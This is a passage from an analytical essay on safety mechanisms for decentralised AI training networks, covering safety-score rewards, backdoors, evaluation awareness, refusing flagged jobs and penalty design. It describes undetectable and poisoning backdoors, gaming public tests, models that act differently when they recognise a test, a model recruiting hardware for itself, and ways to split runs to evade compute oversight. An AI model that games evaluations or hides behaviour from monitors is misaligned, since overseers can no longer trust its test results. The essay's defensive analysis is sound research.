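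A contributor who filters more strictly than the rest can lose income under Gauntlet's formula. Issued shards would prevent this. However, a dangerous document that the filter misses can then reach many contributors instead of one. The network can correct the shards for later rounds, but the model will already have trained on the document.

Issued shards are therefore the better basis for payment. The network could publish commitments to the shards and reward a contributor only if its signed record is unbroken and every batch matches its assigned shard. Contributors could no longer bring better data, which Gauntlet was designed to reward, and whoever compiled the shards would decide what the model could learn.

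## Can rewards depend on passing safety evaluations?

A network that pays for filtered data has to monitor what every contributor trains on, and the finished model may still be dangerous. Testing the model itself looks simpler. Contributors could keep their files private and use their own training methods, and the network would pay them in full only if the model still passed its safety tests.

### Multiplying the reward by a safety score

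Gauntlet already tries each update on the shared model to see how much the loss falls. A validator could run safety tests at the same point. Let $T(\theta)$ be the share of tests that the model with parameters $\theta$ passes. The change due to contributor $p$ is

$$C_p = T(\theta - \beta \Delta_p) - T(\theta)$$

and the network could multiply the contributor's ordinary reward by

$$m_p = \max\big(0,\ \min(1,\ 1 + 20\,C_p)\big)$$

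If Ines's update lowers the pass rate from 95% to 93%, then $C_p$ is −0.02 and $m_p$ is 0.6, so a reward of 10 tokens becomes 6. A drop of five percentage points or more reduces her reward to zero. If the network added the two scores instead, she could offset a dangerous update with a good LossScore. The multiplier is capped at 1 because a bonus for raising the pass rate would reward contributors for making a model that refuses everything.

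Safety tests have to suit the stage of training. Covenant-72B became a chat assistant only after its open run, so refusal tests during the run would have revealed little. Tests of knowledge, such as the multiple-choice questions about biological weapons that O'Brien and colleagues used, work earlier in training.

### One update changes too little

Suppose the network asks the model 1,000 such questions, and an update that includes a forbidden paper raises the number of correct answers by 0.2 on average. After 500 such updates, the model could answer 100 more questions, which is a serious change. But honest updates also flip some answers between right and wrong, roughly at random. If a typical update flips 20 answers, the number correct will usually rise or fall by four or five, over twenty times the paper's effect.

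Adding questions would help slowly, because the random movement also grows, with the square root of their number. To make the paper's effect twice as large as the typical random movement, the validator would need about two million questions per update. It could instead average Ines's results over many rounds, as Gauntlet does with its own scores. At 1,000 questions a round, that would take about 2,000 rounds, but the damage would be done after 500.

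A validator could get a stronger signal by measuring the model's loss on a private collection of forbidden papers, because the loss can reveal changes too small to alter the model's answers. But training on permitted biology texts would also lower that loss, and every validator would have to store the papers that the rule is meant to keep out of circulation. The method also works only for knowledge, since there is no comparable collection of text for measuring a tendency to deceive.

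Testing behaviour takes much longer. Petri, an open-source tool first released by the AI company Anthropic and now maintained by the non-profit Meridian Labs, has one AI model, the auditor, act out a scenario with the model under test while another, the judge, scores the transcript. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) compared leading models using 181 scenarios and two auditors, which made 362 conversations per model, each scored by three judges. A full default audit typically takes a few hours, according to Meridian Labs' guide, *Inspect Petri*. Scoring every submission in one of Covenant-72B's 20-minute rounds would require about 25 such audits, one for the shared model and one for each update.

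Some harm appears only when several contributions combine. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) tampered with two successive stages of the training that follows a model's basic text training. In one set-up, tampering with either stage alone had little effect, but tampering with both planted a working backdoor. They call the misleading result of testing each stage separately the "single-attacker illusion". They studied successive stages, not updates that a network averages in the same round, but a before-and-after test faces the same difficulty with both. Two contributors could each submit half of a backdoor and still receive a multiplier close to 1.

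### Paying everyone or nobody

The network could withhold everyone's pay until a later checkpoint passes a safety evaluation, instead of measuring each update. After 100 rounds, small changes have had time to add up, and one thorough audit can replace thousands of quick ones.

This weakens each contributor's reason to comply. Say 20 contributors each have 1,000 tokens withheld, and leaving the filter off saves each of them 2 tokens a round, or 200 in total. If one contributor, Ines, leaves it off, the checkpoint's chance of passing falls by five percentage points. She saves 200 tokens and loses 50 on average, so she leaves the filter off. If all 20 reason as she does and the effects add up, the checkpoint is certain to fail, and each contributor loses 1,000 tokens to save 200. To change Ines's mind, the network would have to withhold more than 4,000 tokens from her, which is 400 rounds of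 pay. With 40 contributors, each with half as much influence on the result, it would have to withhold more than 8,000.

Shared liability can work where people can watch one another, as neighbours do when they guarantee each other's loans. Contributors to a training run see one another's compressed updates but not the files behind them, so they have no good way to find whoever is putting their pay at risk. The network can't easily identify the culprit afterwards either, because everyone's later training started from a model that already contained the culprit's work.

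Honest contributors also bear risks they cannot control. A rival network could register one contributor, have it damage the model on purpose, and destroy 19,000 tokens of other people's income by giving up 1,000 of its own. Honest contributors could also lose income by chance, because a model that refuses 96% of dangerous requests in the long run will fail a test that requires 95 refusals out of 100 about one time in five. A model that refuses only 90% will pass about 6% of the time. If the network keeps testing similar checkpoints with fresh questions until one passes, it has a roughly 70% chance of getting a pass within 20 attempts.

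A network could combine the two methods by using the multiplier to catch crude damage and withholding a fifth of everyone's pay to address other damage. That would limit honest contributors' losses, but it would also cut Ines's expected loss from 50 tokens to 10.

### Effort goes where the pay is

Even an accurate test covers only part of what makes a model safe. Holmström and Milgrom's *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991) is the standard economic analysis of what happens when an employer can measure only part of a job.

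Suppose a contributor spends $a$ hours a week making the model do well on the network's tests and $b$ hours looking for dangers that the tests don't cover, such as a forbidden paper in translation. The network pays

$$F + p_a a + p_b b$$

where $F$ is a flat fee and $p_a$ and $p_b$ are the rates for each kind of work. If an hour is equally tiring either way, a contributor who wants money puts every hour into whichever task pays more. To get both kinds of work, the network has to pay both at the same rate. But it can't measure $b$, so $p_b$ is zero, and any positive $p_a$ draws all the hours to the tests.

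A hypothetical contributor, Tomás, will do ten hours of safety work a week for a flat fee and divide them sensibly among tasks. Each task has diminishing returns, so $h$ hours on it produce $10\sqrt{h}$ units of safety.

| How the network pays Tomás | Hours on tested and untested dangers | Tested safety | Untested safety | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat fee | 5 and 5 | 22.4 | 22.4 | 44.7 |
| By test results | 10 and 0 | 31.6 | 0 | 31.6 |

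Paying by results raises the measured part by 41% and lowers the total by 29%. The network would see only the improvement.

This is how the model can explain why employers pay fixed wages "even when good, objective output measures are available". *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, Holmström's Nobel lecture (2016), describes how he moved from models focused narrowly on pay for performance to ones in which workers have several tasks and firms also use tools other than money. A token network has few such tools. A flat fee works for Tomás because he would do a decent job anyway, but Ines would collect it and do nothing. An employer could get to know them both and dismiss Ines, whereas on a permissionless network their identities are unknown.

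How much is lost depends on how closely safety on the tests is related to safety outside them, and some evidence is encouraging. In August 2026, Anthropic reported an experiment in which AI agents developed training methods to improve models' results on safety benchmarks. The best method against deception also made the model safer in a Petri audit, which was not one of those benchmarks, and it still worked on a model 4.5 times as large. So improving a test result can improve behaviour outside the test. However, those agents were looking for a general method, while a contributor paid by the score would earn just as much from one that worked only on the test.

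### Public tests and secret tests

The easiest such method is to train on the test itself. If the network publishes its questions, Ines can write a good answer to each and add the questions and answers to her training data. The model will then pass regardless of how it answers questions outside the test.

Secret tests prevent this, but someone has to hold the questions. That person could sell them to a contributor or report a failure that never happened, and outsiders couldn't check whether either had occurred. Contributors could lose income over a result they had to take on trust.

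Delayed disclosure solves part of the problem. The test's author publishes a commitment to the questions before training begins. The contributors then commit to their checkpoint, the author reveals the questions, and anybody with a copy of the model can run the test and compare the result. The author's commitment proves that the questions did not change after the author saw the model. Honest contributors can show that a reported failure was false, at least when the test has clear right answers, but people can still dispute the verdict when a judge has to decide whether a conversation was manipulative.

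The test's author can still leak the questions in advance or choose ones that a favoured contributor's model will pass. Several authors could each supply part of the test, so that no single leak would reveal all of it. Each set of questions can also be used only once, because contributors can train on it as soon as it is public. The network therefore needs a steady supply of new tests and must pay for them.

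### Backdoors that no test finds

Even fresh, secret questions cannot reveal behaviour that appears only on inputs nobody tries. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that such behaviour can be hidden so well that no feasible amount of testing will find it. In their example, a bank hires an outside company to train a model for approving loans, and the company adds a hidden check. If the low-order digits of an application contain a valid digital signature, the model approves the loan. Otherwise it behaves exactly as a model without the check would.

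Only the holder of the secret key can produce such signatures. A tester who found even one application on which the two models differed would have forged a signature, which is infeasible under standard cryptographic assumptions. The construction works for any model, provided the tester can only submit inputs and see the outputs. In a token network, the pass rates before and after such a change would be identical, and the contributor would get a multiplier of 1.

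Goldwasser and colleagues have a stronger result that holds even when testers can read every parameter and all the training data. The dishonest trainer follows the prescribed procedure on the prescribed data and tampers only with the random numbers that start the training. Under other cryptographic assumptions, no efficient method can distinguish the resulting model from an honestly trained one. The proof covers particular kinds of simple network and does not show how to do this to a 72-billion-parameter language model. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) extends the idea to language models that the attacker has deliberately scrambled. A contributor whose update the network averages with 16 others has much less control than the company in the loan example.

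An attacker with less control may still be able to plant a cruder backdoor. In *Backdoor Attacks on Decentralised Post-Training* (Ersoy, Blagoev and colleagues, 2026), a team that includes Gensyn researchers tested an attacker who controlled only an intermediate slice of a model and none of the data. The attacker's backdoor still worked in 60% of cases after further safety training.

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, October 2026) shows that the danger is smaller when attackers can plant a backdoor only through the labels of poisoned training examples (the answers attached to them). If the training can teach the model which inputs are triggers, a defender with as many labelled examples can run the same training and learn to recognise them too. Attackers therefore cannot use this method to plant a rule that is too hard for the defender to learn. Experiments on four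 language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters agreed with the proof.

The defender needs full access to the model and a representative set of triggers, which may be hard to collect before anyone has used the backdoor. Kaneko's proof also excludes attackers who alter the parameters directly or choose the randomness. Gauntlet's contributors can do both, because nobody checks how they produced their updates. A signed training record or a full replay would take away most of that freedom. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest verifying the training, with random numbers that the trainer did not choose. So a network that uses safety evaluations still needs the evidence about training that the earlier methods were meant to provide.

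Another possibility is to remove a backdoor without finding it. A little further training may not be enough, since Goldwasser and colleagues show how to build backdoors that survive it. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, 2024) describes methods that provably remove even undetectable backdoors. One of them requires the correct answers to follow a certain mathematical pattern, which is a demanding condition for a model that writes open-ended text.

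### Models that recognise a test

A model may also behave differently because it recognises the test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites a figure from Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of audit transcripts, readings of the model's internal state linked an awareness of being tested to a choice it made, compared with 32% for the earlier Opus 5. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no such awareness to nearly the level of American models within months.

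The effect on test results is less clear. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small, tentative experiment in which the model took a forbidden shortcut in 34% of attempts, and in 7% when the prompt mentioned a benchmark of agent behaviour. But *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) found that all six models studied did worse in safety tests than in comparable real use. Telling a model what the test measured made a significant difference, but telling it only that it was in a test did not.

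A pass mark is hard to set when an evaluation could either overstate or understate a model's safety. Networks that train weaker models may have less of this problem for now, but it is likely to grow as their models improve. Paying contributors for passing would make it worse, because a contributor could earn the full reward by training the model to recognise the network's style of test and behave well on those tests.

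### Trishool pays for tests

Trishool, subnet 23 on Bittensor, is the nearest thing to a market in safety evaluations, but its contributors do no training. According to Trishool's instructions, each contributor may submit one prompt a day, of at most 2,500 characters, meant to expose a trait such as deception or a desire for power. Validators give the prompt to a version of Petri, which uses it to question five models, one of them misaligned. The prompt scores 1 if Petri identifies the misaligned model and 0 if it doesn't. Random guessing would succeed one time in five. An AI judge rejects prompts that are too similar to earlier ones, and a central platform supplies the weights that validators put on the chain.

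*6,000 Hours of Red-Teaming* (2026), published by the operator, Astroware, reports that 392 participants took part in 32 challenges over ten weeks. Reviewers cut about 40% of the candidate scenarios and kept 200. In one, an AI system reviewing a hospital's records discovers that the chief executive approved unsafe surgical gauze. Many scenarios come in pairs that differ in one detail, such as how badly the patient was hurt, so that researchers can see what changes the model's behaviour. If the title's figure is right, the work came to about 30 hours for each scenario kept.

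Nobody independent seems to have assessed whether these scenarios find problems that others miss. TAO Daily's *How Trishool Scales Anthropic's Petri Framework through Bittensor* comes from Bittensor's trade press and repeats the operator's figures. Astroware submitted the scenarios to the Petri project in March 2026 and described the submission as live, meaning only that the maintainers could consider it. They don't appear to have added the scenarios to Petri's standard set, which had 181 in January and has "over 170" according to Meridian Labs' current guide. When Anthropic announced the handover of Petri to Meridian Labs, it named the UK's AI Security Institute as an outside user and did not mention Trishool.

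The project has since moved towards selling protection for finished models. Astroware's *Halo4B-guard-alpha* is a small model that screens users' requests, trained partly on attacks that Trishool's contributors found. Its average F1 score, which combines how many dangerous requests it catches with how many of its alarms are correct, is 0.865, compared with 0.858 for its base model. TAO Daily's *Trishool (SN23) Partners with Velantris* reports a deal to build the Halo safeguards into a company's AI agents. Another subnet, Aurelius, also pays people to find and document models' failures, according to TAO Daily's *Difference Between Trishool (SN23) and Aurelius (SN37)*.

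Trishool shows that tokens can buy safety tests from strangers. A network with delayed disclosure would need such tests, but getting enough of them would be difficult. A network that used up 200 scenarios on a checkpoint every week would need ten times what Trishool produced in those ten weeks.

Trishool places no condition on anyone's training. In TAO Daily's *Ventura Labs Hosts Nav Kumar, Discusses Trishool, AI Alignment, Subnet 23*, however, Kumar says he wants to score the models that other subnets train. A training subnet could include such a score in its payment formula. If the score were based on the 200 published scenarios, contributors could download them and train on them before their models were scored.

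## Can a network refuse flagged training jobs, and where would they go?

A safety evaluation doesn't help against a customer who wants a dangerous model. Someone who offers tokens for a model that tricks people out of their bank passwords would reject any version that passed the network's refusal tests. The network can stop the customer only if its contributors refuse the job and they cannot find anyone else to do it.

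Flagged training jobs arise mainly on markets where contributors, usually called providers, rent out their processors and customers bring their own training work.

### What a provider can see

A customer might want to fine-tune a published 7-billion-parameter model on 20,000 fraudulent emails. The provider could examine the code, the data, the size of the job or the customer.

The code is probably a standard fine-tuning script that another customer uses to train a model on recipes. The data are more informative about the job's purpose, but a bank might train a fraud detector on the same 20,000 emails.

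A training job's size is its easiest property to measure. Ansari (2026) points out in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that cloud companies already record chip types, chip-hours, power use and network traffic for commercial reasons such as billing. Classifiers using such measurements have recognised AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs. However, nobody has systematically tested them on customers who disguise their work, and they would be little help on a market where most customers are training or running models anyway. Size can reveal a huge training run, but fine-tuning on 20,000 emails might take one machine a few hours and not stand out.

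That leaves the customer's identity to distinguish the bank from the fraudster. Ansari rates identity checks, like those banks run on new clients, as feasible in the near term. The provider would ask who owns the customer's company and what the job is for. On a token network, however, the provider may know the customer only as a blockchain address, and the customer can create a new one in seconds.

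Encryption can hide the code and data as well. Ordinary encryption protects files in transit and on disk, but the processor has to decrypt them for training, so the machine's owner can still read them. Secure hardware, which a network might use for its attestations, hides them from the owner too. Honest customers want that protection for their trade secrets, but it would also hide the fraudulent emails. Ansari cites an assessment that nobody can yet check a job inside secure hardware in detail without looking at the customer's code or data. Splitting the model across machines, as IOTA does, would also hide the emails from every provider except those that hold the first layer.

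### Who keeps the list

Providers who can't judge every job themselves could consult a list of flagged ones. It might contain the addresses of known fraudsters and the fingerprints of known datasets. Customers could easily evade the list with a new address or a slightly edited dataset.

Somebody also has to decide what goes on the list, and private companies already do this on blockchains. A stablecoin is a token whose issuer tries to keep its value fixed, usually at one dollar, and some issuers can freeze the tokens at any address. *Ordering Power is Sanctioning Power* (2026) examined freezes of two stablecoins, USDT and USDC. More than 94% of the freezes had no matching entry on the public US sanctions list, so the issuers were acting on other grounds. The frozen addresses held about $1.5 billion. The issuers can enforce their lists because they control every unit of their token, whereas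 nobody controls every processor on a computing market.

Akash Network, a blockchain marketplace for computing, accepts even gaming cards in people's homes for running, fine-tuning and training models. *Provider Content Moderation* (Murty, 2024) proposes tools that would let Akash's providers check jobs against a database of known offensive applications. The community would compile the database by region, and each provider could edit it to fit its own policies. The stated aim is to protect providers' reputations. The proposal was still a draft when Akash last updated it in July 2025, with completion expected by the end of 2026. The tools would help providers that want to refuse flagged jobs, but the proposal includes no penalty for accepting them.

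Akash has firmer rules for its chat service, which it runs as any company runs a website. Akash Network's *Terms of Service* forbid using AkashChat for illegal activities or to generate malware, and Akash can suspend violators' accounts. The terms do not cover jobs that customers place with independent providers.

### One willing provider is enough

If each of $n$ providers independently refuses a flagged job with probability $q$, the chance that at least one accepts is

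$$P = 1 - q^n$$

If 200 providers each refuse 99% of flagged jobs, at least one will still accept a given job 87% of the time. Cutting that to 5% would require each provider to refuse about 99.97% of flagged jobs, accepting only one in roughly 3,900.

If providers use a shared list, their refusals are no longer independent. If all 200 providers follow the list and it catches 99% of flagged jobs, only 1% get through. But if one provider ignores the list and accepts any paying job, every flagged job can go there.

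Large jobs are easier to block. If a run needs ten of the 200 providers at once, and each has a 1% chance of accepting, the chance of finding ten that accept is below one in 10,000. Refusal could therefore stop a large training run long before it could stop someone fine-tuning a small model on fraudulent emails.

### The Tornado Cash sanctions

Ethereum provides the closest thing to a natural experiment. Tornado Cash is a set of smart contracts that hide who paid whom. Users deposit a standard amount, such as 1 ether, into a common pool and later use a secret key to withdraw it to a different account. North Korean hackers sent stolen tokens through it after a theft of more than $600 million in early 2022. On 8 August 2022 the US Treasury prohibited Americans from dealing with it, according to *How Censorship Resistant Are Decentralized Systems?* (2025), a Liberty Street Economics article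 by economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York.

Most Ethereum transactions now go through three parties. A *builder* assembles them into a block, a *relay* forwards the most profitable block it receives, and a *proposer*, the validator whose turn it is, adds the block to the chain. After the sanctions, many builders and relays left out transactions that involved Tornado Cash.

The share of Ethereum blocks that came through filtering relays reached 80% in November 2022 and fell to 27% by May 2023, according to The Block's *Ethereum's OFAC-compliant blocks fall to 27%* (2023). (OFAC is the US Treasury's sanctions office.) Even at the peak, if each block had an independent 20% chance of accepting a Tornado Cash transaction, the transaction would wait five blocks on average, or one minute. The measured delay was smaller, with filtered transactions taking 85% longer on average to get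 into a block in the months after Ethereum adopted this way of building blocks. According to Blockworks' *Ethereum Reverses Post-Merge Censorship Trend*, filtering would not really shut transactions out until it covered about 99% of blocks.

The filters also missed some transactions. *Ethereum's Proposer-Builder Separation* (2023) found that every relay that promised to exclude sanctioned transactions let some through, although far fewer than the other relays did. When the Treasury added addresses to its sanctions list on 8 November 2022, some relays were slow to update their filters, according to *SoK* (2022), a survey of the block-building market. These relays had to match exact addresses from a public list, which is much easier than recognising a training job.

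*The Impact of Sanctions on decentralised Privacy Tools* (2025) tracked Tornado Cash on three blockchains until June 2025 and found that use collapsed after the sanctions and did not recover when the Treasury lifted them. *Regulating Decentralized Systems* (Brownworth, Durfee and colleagues, 2024) also found a lasting fall in the number of transactions and the variety of users, but it reports that net flows into most of the pools recovered and passed their earlier level.

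A delay of a few seconds can hardly explain the lost users. The sanctions applied to users as well as relays, so an American who deposited ether risked breaking the law no matter how quickly the transaction went through. This suggests that a law against ordering a fraudulent model might deter more customers than a network's refusal to train it.

### Law, fees and conviction

Legal exposure is a better explanation than slashing for why relays left out Tornado Cash transactions, since Ethereum imposed no token penalty for including them. The software company Labrys argued in Blockworks' *Is Ethereum Censorship a Concern Post-Merge?* that relay operators are ordinary businesses, many of them American. Liberty Street Economics also found that builders changed their stance as the legal situation changed.

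The ten largest proposers, by contrast, kept to the same policy from month to month. The top two, which together added about 40% of blocks, accepted blocks containing Tornado Cash transactions throughout. Those blocks paid 15% to 23% less in fees, so the two proposers do not seem to have accepted them for the money. The New York Fed's economists conclude that some large proposers value an open network for its own sake.

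A profit motive may still have helped a little. *Expanding Mempool Perspectives*, a post on an Ethereum research forum, describes how small builders batched the transactions that others refused into blocks. Once enough fees have accumulated, such a block can outbid a filtered one. But one willing supplier was enough, since from August 2023 a single company, Titan Builder, built nearly all the Tornado Cash blocks that the two largest proposers accepted.

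Some Ethereum researchers now want token penalties for refusing transactions. *Accountable Transaction Inclusion Lists* (2026) proposes taking a builder's entire reward for the block if it keeps leaving out listed transactions, which would make sustained filtering roughly ten times as expensive as under earlier proposals. A training network could use the same mechanism to punish contributors for refusing flagged jobs or for accepting them, depending on who writes the rule.

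In November 2024, a US appeals court ruled that the Treasury had exceeded its powers in sanctioning Tornado Cash's unalterable contracts, because the sanctions law covers only property and contracts that nobody can alter are not anyone's property. The ruling did not extend to the parts that token holders controlled by vote, which an attacker had briefly taken over in 2023. The Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025. Filtering continues because other addresses remain on the sanctions list. In a recent 24-hour sample from MEV Watch, a tracking site that campaigns against filtering, relays that filter made about 39% of deliveries to proposers.

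Courts have found it easier to hold a group of people liable. Ooki DAO was an organisation whose token holders voted on how to run a trading service. The US derivatives regulator sued it for operating without registration. In June 2023, a federal court in California ruled that the DAO was legally a "person" and ordered it to pay about $640,000 and shut down its website. The regulator had argued in a related settlement that holders who vote are members of the organisation and share its liability. The judgment is a limited precedent because nobody defended the DAO in court and the order was against the organisation, not individual voters.

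Token holders who voted to accept fraudulent training jobs could face a similar claim, at least in the United States. Companies that rent out processors under their own names would be even easier to sue. Ines, who works from home under a blockchain address, faces less legal risk, and she is the kind of contributor a permissionless network is designed to attract.

### Where the job goes next

A rejected customer has three alternatives: a fork without the rule, a rival network that never had it, or private training.

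Relays are an example of the fork. The Defiant reports that Flashbots, which ran the dominant relay, published the relay's code the day after it confirmed that it would comply with the sanctions. Other operators could then run relays without the filter. The share of filtered blocks fell from 80% to 65% by 9 December 2022, which an Ethereum educator quoted in CryptoSlate's *Ethereum OPAC compliant blocks in decline after touching 80%* (2022) partly credited to the open code and the new relays. According to MEV Watch, proposers could switch relays at no cost.

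Leaving a training network is harder, because a fork starts with a token nobody has bought and must persuade contributors to bring their hardware. Long (2024), in *Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem*, describes a design that would make forks much harder. The model's parameters would stay in pieces across the network, and assembling a usable copy would cost at least as much as training the model again. Customers would have to run the model through the network, and contributors would share the income. Fine-tuning the model for fraud would require many participants to agree. Long left the technical details to later work. Covenant-72B does not follow this design, since its checkpoints are published and can be used outside the network.

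A rival network attracts contributors if it pays better. For somebody who cares only about money, the safe network has to satisfy a participation condition:

$$w_{\text{safe}} \ge w_{\text{elsewhere}} + c$$

Here $w_{\text{safe}}$ is what the contributor earns on the safe network, $w_{\text{elsewhere}}$ is what the best alternative pays, and $c$ is the cost of compliance. Suppose Ines could earn $100 a week from ordinary jobs on a rival network and another $5 from flagged ones. On the safe network, screening jobs costs her $3 a week in time and computing, and she loses an average of $2 a week in deposits to mistaken verdicts. The safe network must pay her at least $110 a week, or she will leave.

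The extra money has to come from customers who prefer a network with the rule, or from people who buy its tokens. The network needs less of it if some providers will give up income for a principle. Some Ethereum proposers did so by accepting less profitable blocks, and others might do the same for safety. However, a fraudster needs only one willing provider, so the safe network needs nearly all of them to hold out.

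Private training doesn't require a network. The customer with 20,000 emails can rent a processor from an ordinary cloud company or buy a gaming card. Refusal may delay him and expose him to an identity check, but it can't prevent him from getting the model.

### Runs that nobody can switch off

Another worry is whether anybody could halt a large run that had become dangerous, which Long calls the "No-Off problem". The owner of a data centre can cut the power, but a network keeps running as long as enough participants stay to hold the whole model. To stop it, nearly all of them would have to leave within a short time.

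Token rewards make that harder. A highly capable model brings in more income, so participants lose more by leaving, and that income attracts newcomers to replace those who leave. Long adds that a model able to influence people might recruit hardware for itself.

As an emergency measure, he suggests that outsiders who considered a run dangerous could repeatedly join it and send in harmful updates until training failed. They would lose their deposits each time, but a government might accept the expense. Better verification would make this harder, and near-perfect verification at low cost would rule it out, because the checks that catch the saboteurs described in earlier sections would also catch these outsiders.

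Kryś and colleagues share the concern about shutdown and also worry that community runs are hard to detect. Regulators can spot a large data centre by its size and power use, but community runs spread their hardware over many places and communicate rarely. INTELLECT-1's contributors, for example, synchronised only once every 38 minutes. A developer could also divide a run among several cloud companies so that each one sees a job below the legal reporting threshold. Kryś and colleagues think cloud companies could help detect this by sharing information.

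Current networks are easier to stop than the future ones Long describes, because a court can act against their central parts, such as Covenant-72B's storage company and lead validator. Once the finished model is public, whoever has the hardware to run it controls how it is used. Kryś and colleagues note that running a powerful model for many users still takes specialised hardware, usually in data centres, where governments can intervene.

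### Registering the hardware

*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) calculates the cost of deliberately evading such oversight. It models a wealthy developer who hides a training run by spreading it over many sites joined by ordinary internet connections. Each site has at most the computing power of 16 H100s, above which a proposed international agreement would require registration. The table gives the cheapest set-up for crossing each of three legal or proposed limits on training, measured in FLOP (single arithmetic operations).

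| Training compute | Limit crossed | Sites | Hardware cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{24}$ FLOP | Proposed international ban | 2 | $1.6 million |
| $10^{25}$ FLOP | EU AI Act's threshold for extra safety duties | 34 | $31 million |
| $10^{26}$ FLOP | California's SB 53 | 4,706 | $3.8 billion |

The hidden runs are inefficient. Rahman estimates that a well-planned run in one data centre could produce as good a model as the largest of them with about a fifth of the computation. His figures for thousands of sites are rough because they extrapolate from experiments with at most 16 copies of a model.

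Rahman recommends that registration depend on memory as well as computing power. Fifty older A100 chips have just under the computing power of 16 H100s, the current limit, but more than three times the memory, so they can hold a much larger model. Adding a memory limit of 1,280 gigabytes, the amount in 16 H100s, would raise the cost of a hidden $10^{25}$ run by about half and require roughly five times as many sites for a model of the same quality. More sites mean more staff who might report the operation. Rahman also favours whistleblower rewards, short-notice inspections and a chip registry. He considers monitoring internet traffic nearly useless, because the evader can disguise the pattern.

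Unlike a secretive developer, an open token network has to recruit in public. Authorities would know about the run but not who was contributing, and registration could supply the names. By Rahman's chip figures, a Covenant-72B contributor's eight B200s equal about 18 H100s in computing power and have more than 1,400 gigabytes of memory. Either limit would require every such contributor to register. The Tornado Cash episode suggests that businesses obey when a government knows who they are, so registration might do more than any deposit to get large jobs refused. It would not cover small jobs, such as training a fraud model on a gaming card.

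### The distance to the frontier and the case for openness

How urgent this is depends partly on what open networks can train. Rahman puts Covenant-72B at $4.8 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP and cites an estimate of $6.6 \times 10^{25}$ for OpenAI's GPT-5, nearly 140 times as much. GPT-5 dates from August 2025, so the gap to the newest models is probably wider. In 2024, Long argued that token rewards could close such a gap, because Bitcoin's miners used about 17 gigawatts of power, while the 350,000 H100s that Meta planned to own would draw about 0.24. Bitcoin shows that people will buy enormous amounts of hardware to earn tokens, but mining chips can't train language models and, unlike training, mining requires almost no communication between machines.

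Kryś and colleagues take no side on whether decentralised AI is good or bad. They suggest that governments may not need to intervene if decentralised AI stays well behind the leading companies and defences against misuse improve.

Long, whose company Pluralis Research develops these networks, thinks they would reduce risk overall despite the No-Off problem. A few companies now decide what the most capable models treat as true, and he worries about pupils everywhere learning politics and economics from tutors built on the same two or three models. Smaller countries could contribute hardware to a shared model and get a say in its design, which they can't get by buying access from an American company. Kryś and colleagues also think cheap, collectively owned models could protect people and nations from losing economic and political power.

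Long's case rests partly on transparency, since he expects everyone to know the training recipe and data. But in Gauntlet's first large run, contributors could add text that the organisers never saw. Long also concedes that participants with more hardware would have more influence.

To stop a fraudster from finding a host, someone must be able to make almost every provider obey one list of banned jobs. That person could also use the list to block a political opponent's or competitor's model. Wrongful bans can take a long time to overturn. The US Treasury's ban on Tornado Cash stood for more than two years before an appeals court found it unlawful. A training network that enforced its list as thoroughly as safety requires would need a much faster way to correct mistakes.

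## How large must stakes and penalties be?

The penalty needed to deter a contributor who cares only about money depends on the chance of getting caught, what the violation is worth, and whether the contributor keeps the benefit after getting caught.

### The deterrence condition

Suppose a contributor has locked up a stake $S$ and earns a reward $R$ for a training job that costs it $c$ to do honestly. Breaking the rule saves $s$ of that cost. It also brings a benefit $B$ from outside the network, such as a payment from somebody who wants a model that can explain how to make viruses spread. With probability $p$, the network detects the violation, withholds the reward and takes the whole stake. Assume for now that detection also eliminates the outside benefit, because the network discards the bad update before anyone can use it.

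Honest work then earns $R - c$. Cheating earns, on average,

$$(1-p)(R+B) - pS - (c-s)$$

Honesty pays at least as well when

$$p(R+S) \ge s + (1-p)B$$

The left side is what a cheat expects to lose, and the right side is what it expects to gain.

Suppose the reward is 100 tokens, cheating saves 5 tokens, and the chance of detection is 5%. If cheating brings no outside benefit, the network needs no stake, because the expected loss of reward equals the saving. If the outside benefit is worth 1,000 tokens, the expected gain from cheating rises to 955 tokens, and the stake must be at least 19,000 tokens, or 190 times the reward.

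In an open training run, detection will often come too late to destroy the benefit, because the network uses each update before a replay can finish. If the cheat keeps $B$ whatever happens, the condition becomes stricter:

$$p(R+S) \ge s + B$$

| Chance of detection | Stake needed if detection destroys the benefit | Stake needed if the cheat keeps it |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19,000 | 20,000 |
| 50% | 910 | 1,910 |
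| 100% | 0 | 905 |

At a 5% detection rate, the two cases hardly differ because cheating usually goes undetected. With perfect detection, the network can do without a stake only if it can also undo the harm.

Expulsion also costs a contributor its future profit, which adds to the left side, though perhaps not much. *The Economic Limits of Permissionless Consensus* (Budish, Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden, 2024) expects the marginal participant in an open blockchain to break even, because people can join and leave easily. A contributor that only breaks even loses no future profit when expelled.

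### Making small frauds unprofitable

In *Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2024) consider the case where $B$ is zero. After forgeries defeated the original proof-of-learning, they gave up on catching every false log and tried to ensure that nobody profits from submitting one.

In this scheme, the network computes a random seed from the latest blockchain block and the contributor's identity. The seed fixes the order of the training data, so a model that somebody prepared earlier or copied from a rival will not match. The contributor trains in stages and publishes a fingerprint of the parameters after each one. The verifier then secretly draws a few stages, asks for the parameters before and after each, and repeats the training in between. The results have to match, which requires the reproducible arithmetic that slows training on mixed hardware.

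Suppose the reward is 100 tokens, training costs 50, and the verifier checks 10 of 1,000 stages. A contributor who skips 100 stages saves 5 tokens but passes only about 35% of the time, so its average profit falls from 50 tokens to a loss of 10. Skipping one stage is safer, since the contributor passes 99% of the time, but it saves only 0.05 tokens and loses an average of one token in reward.

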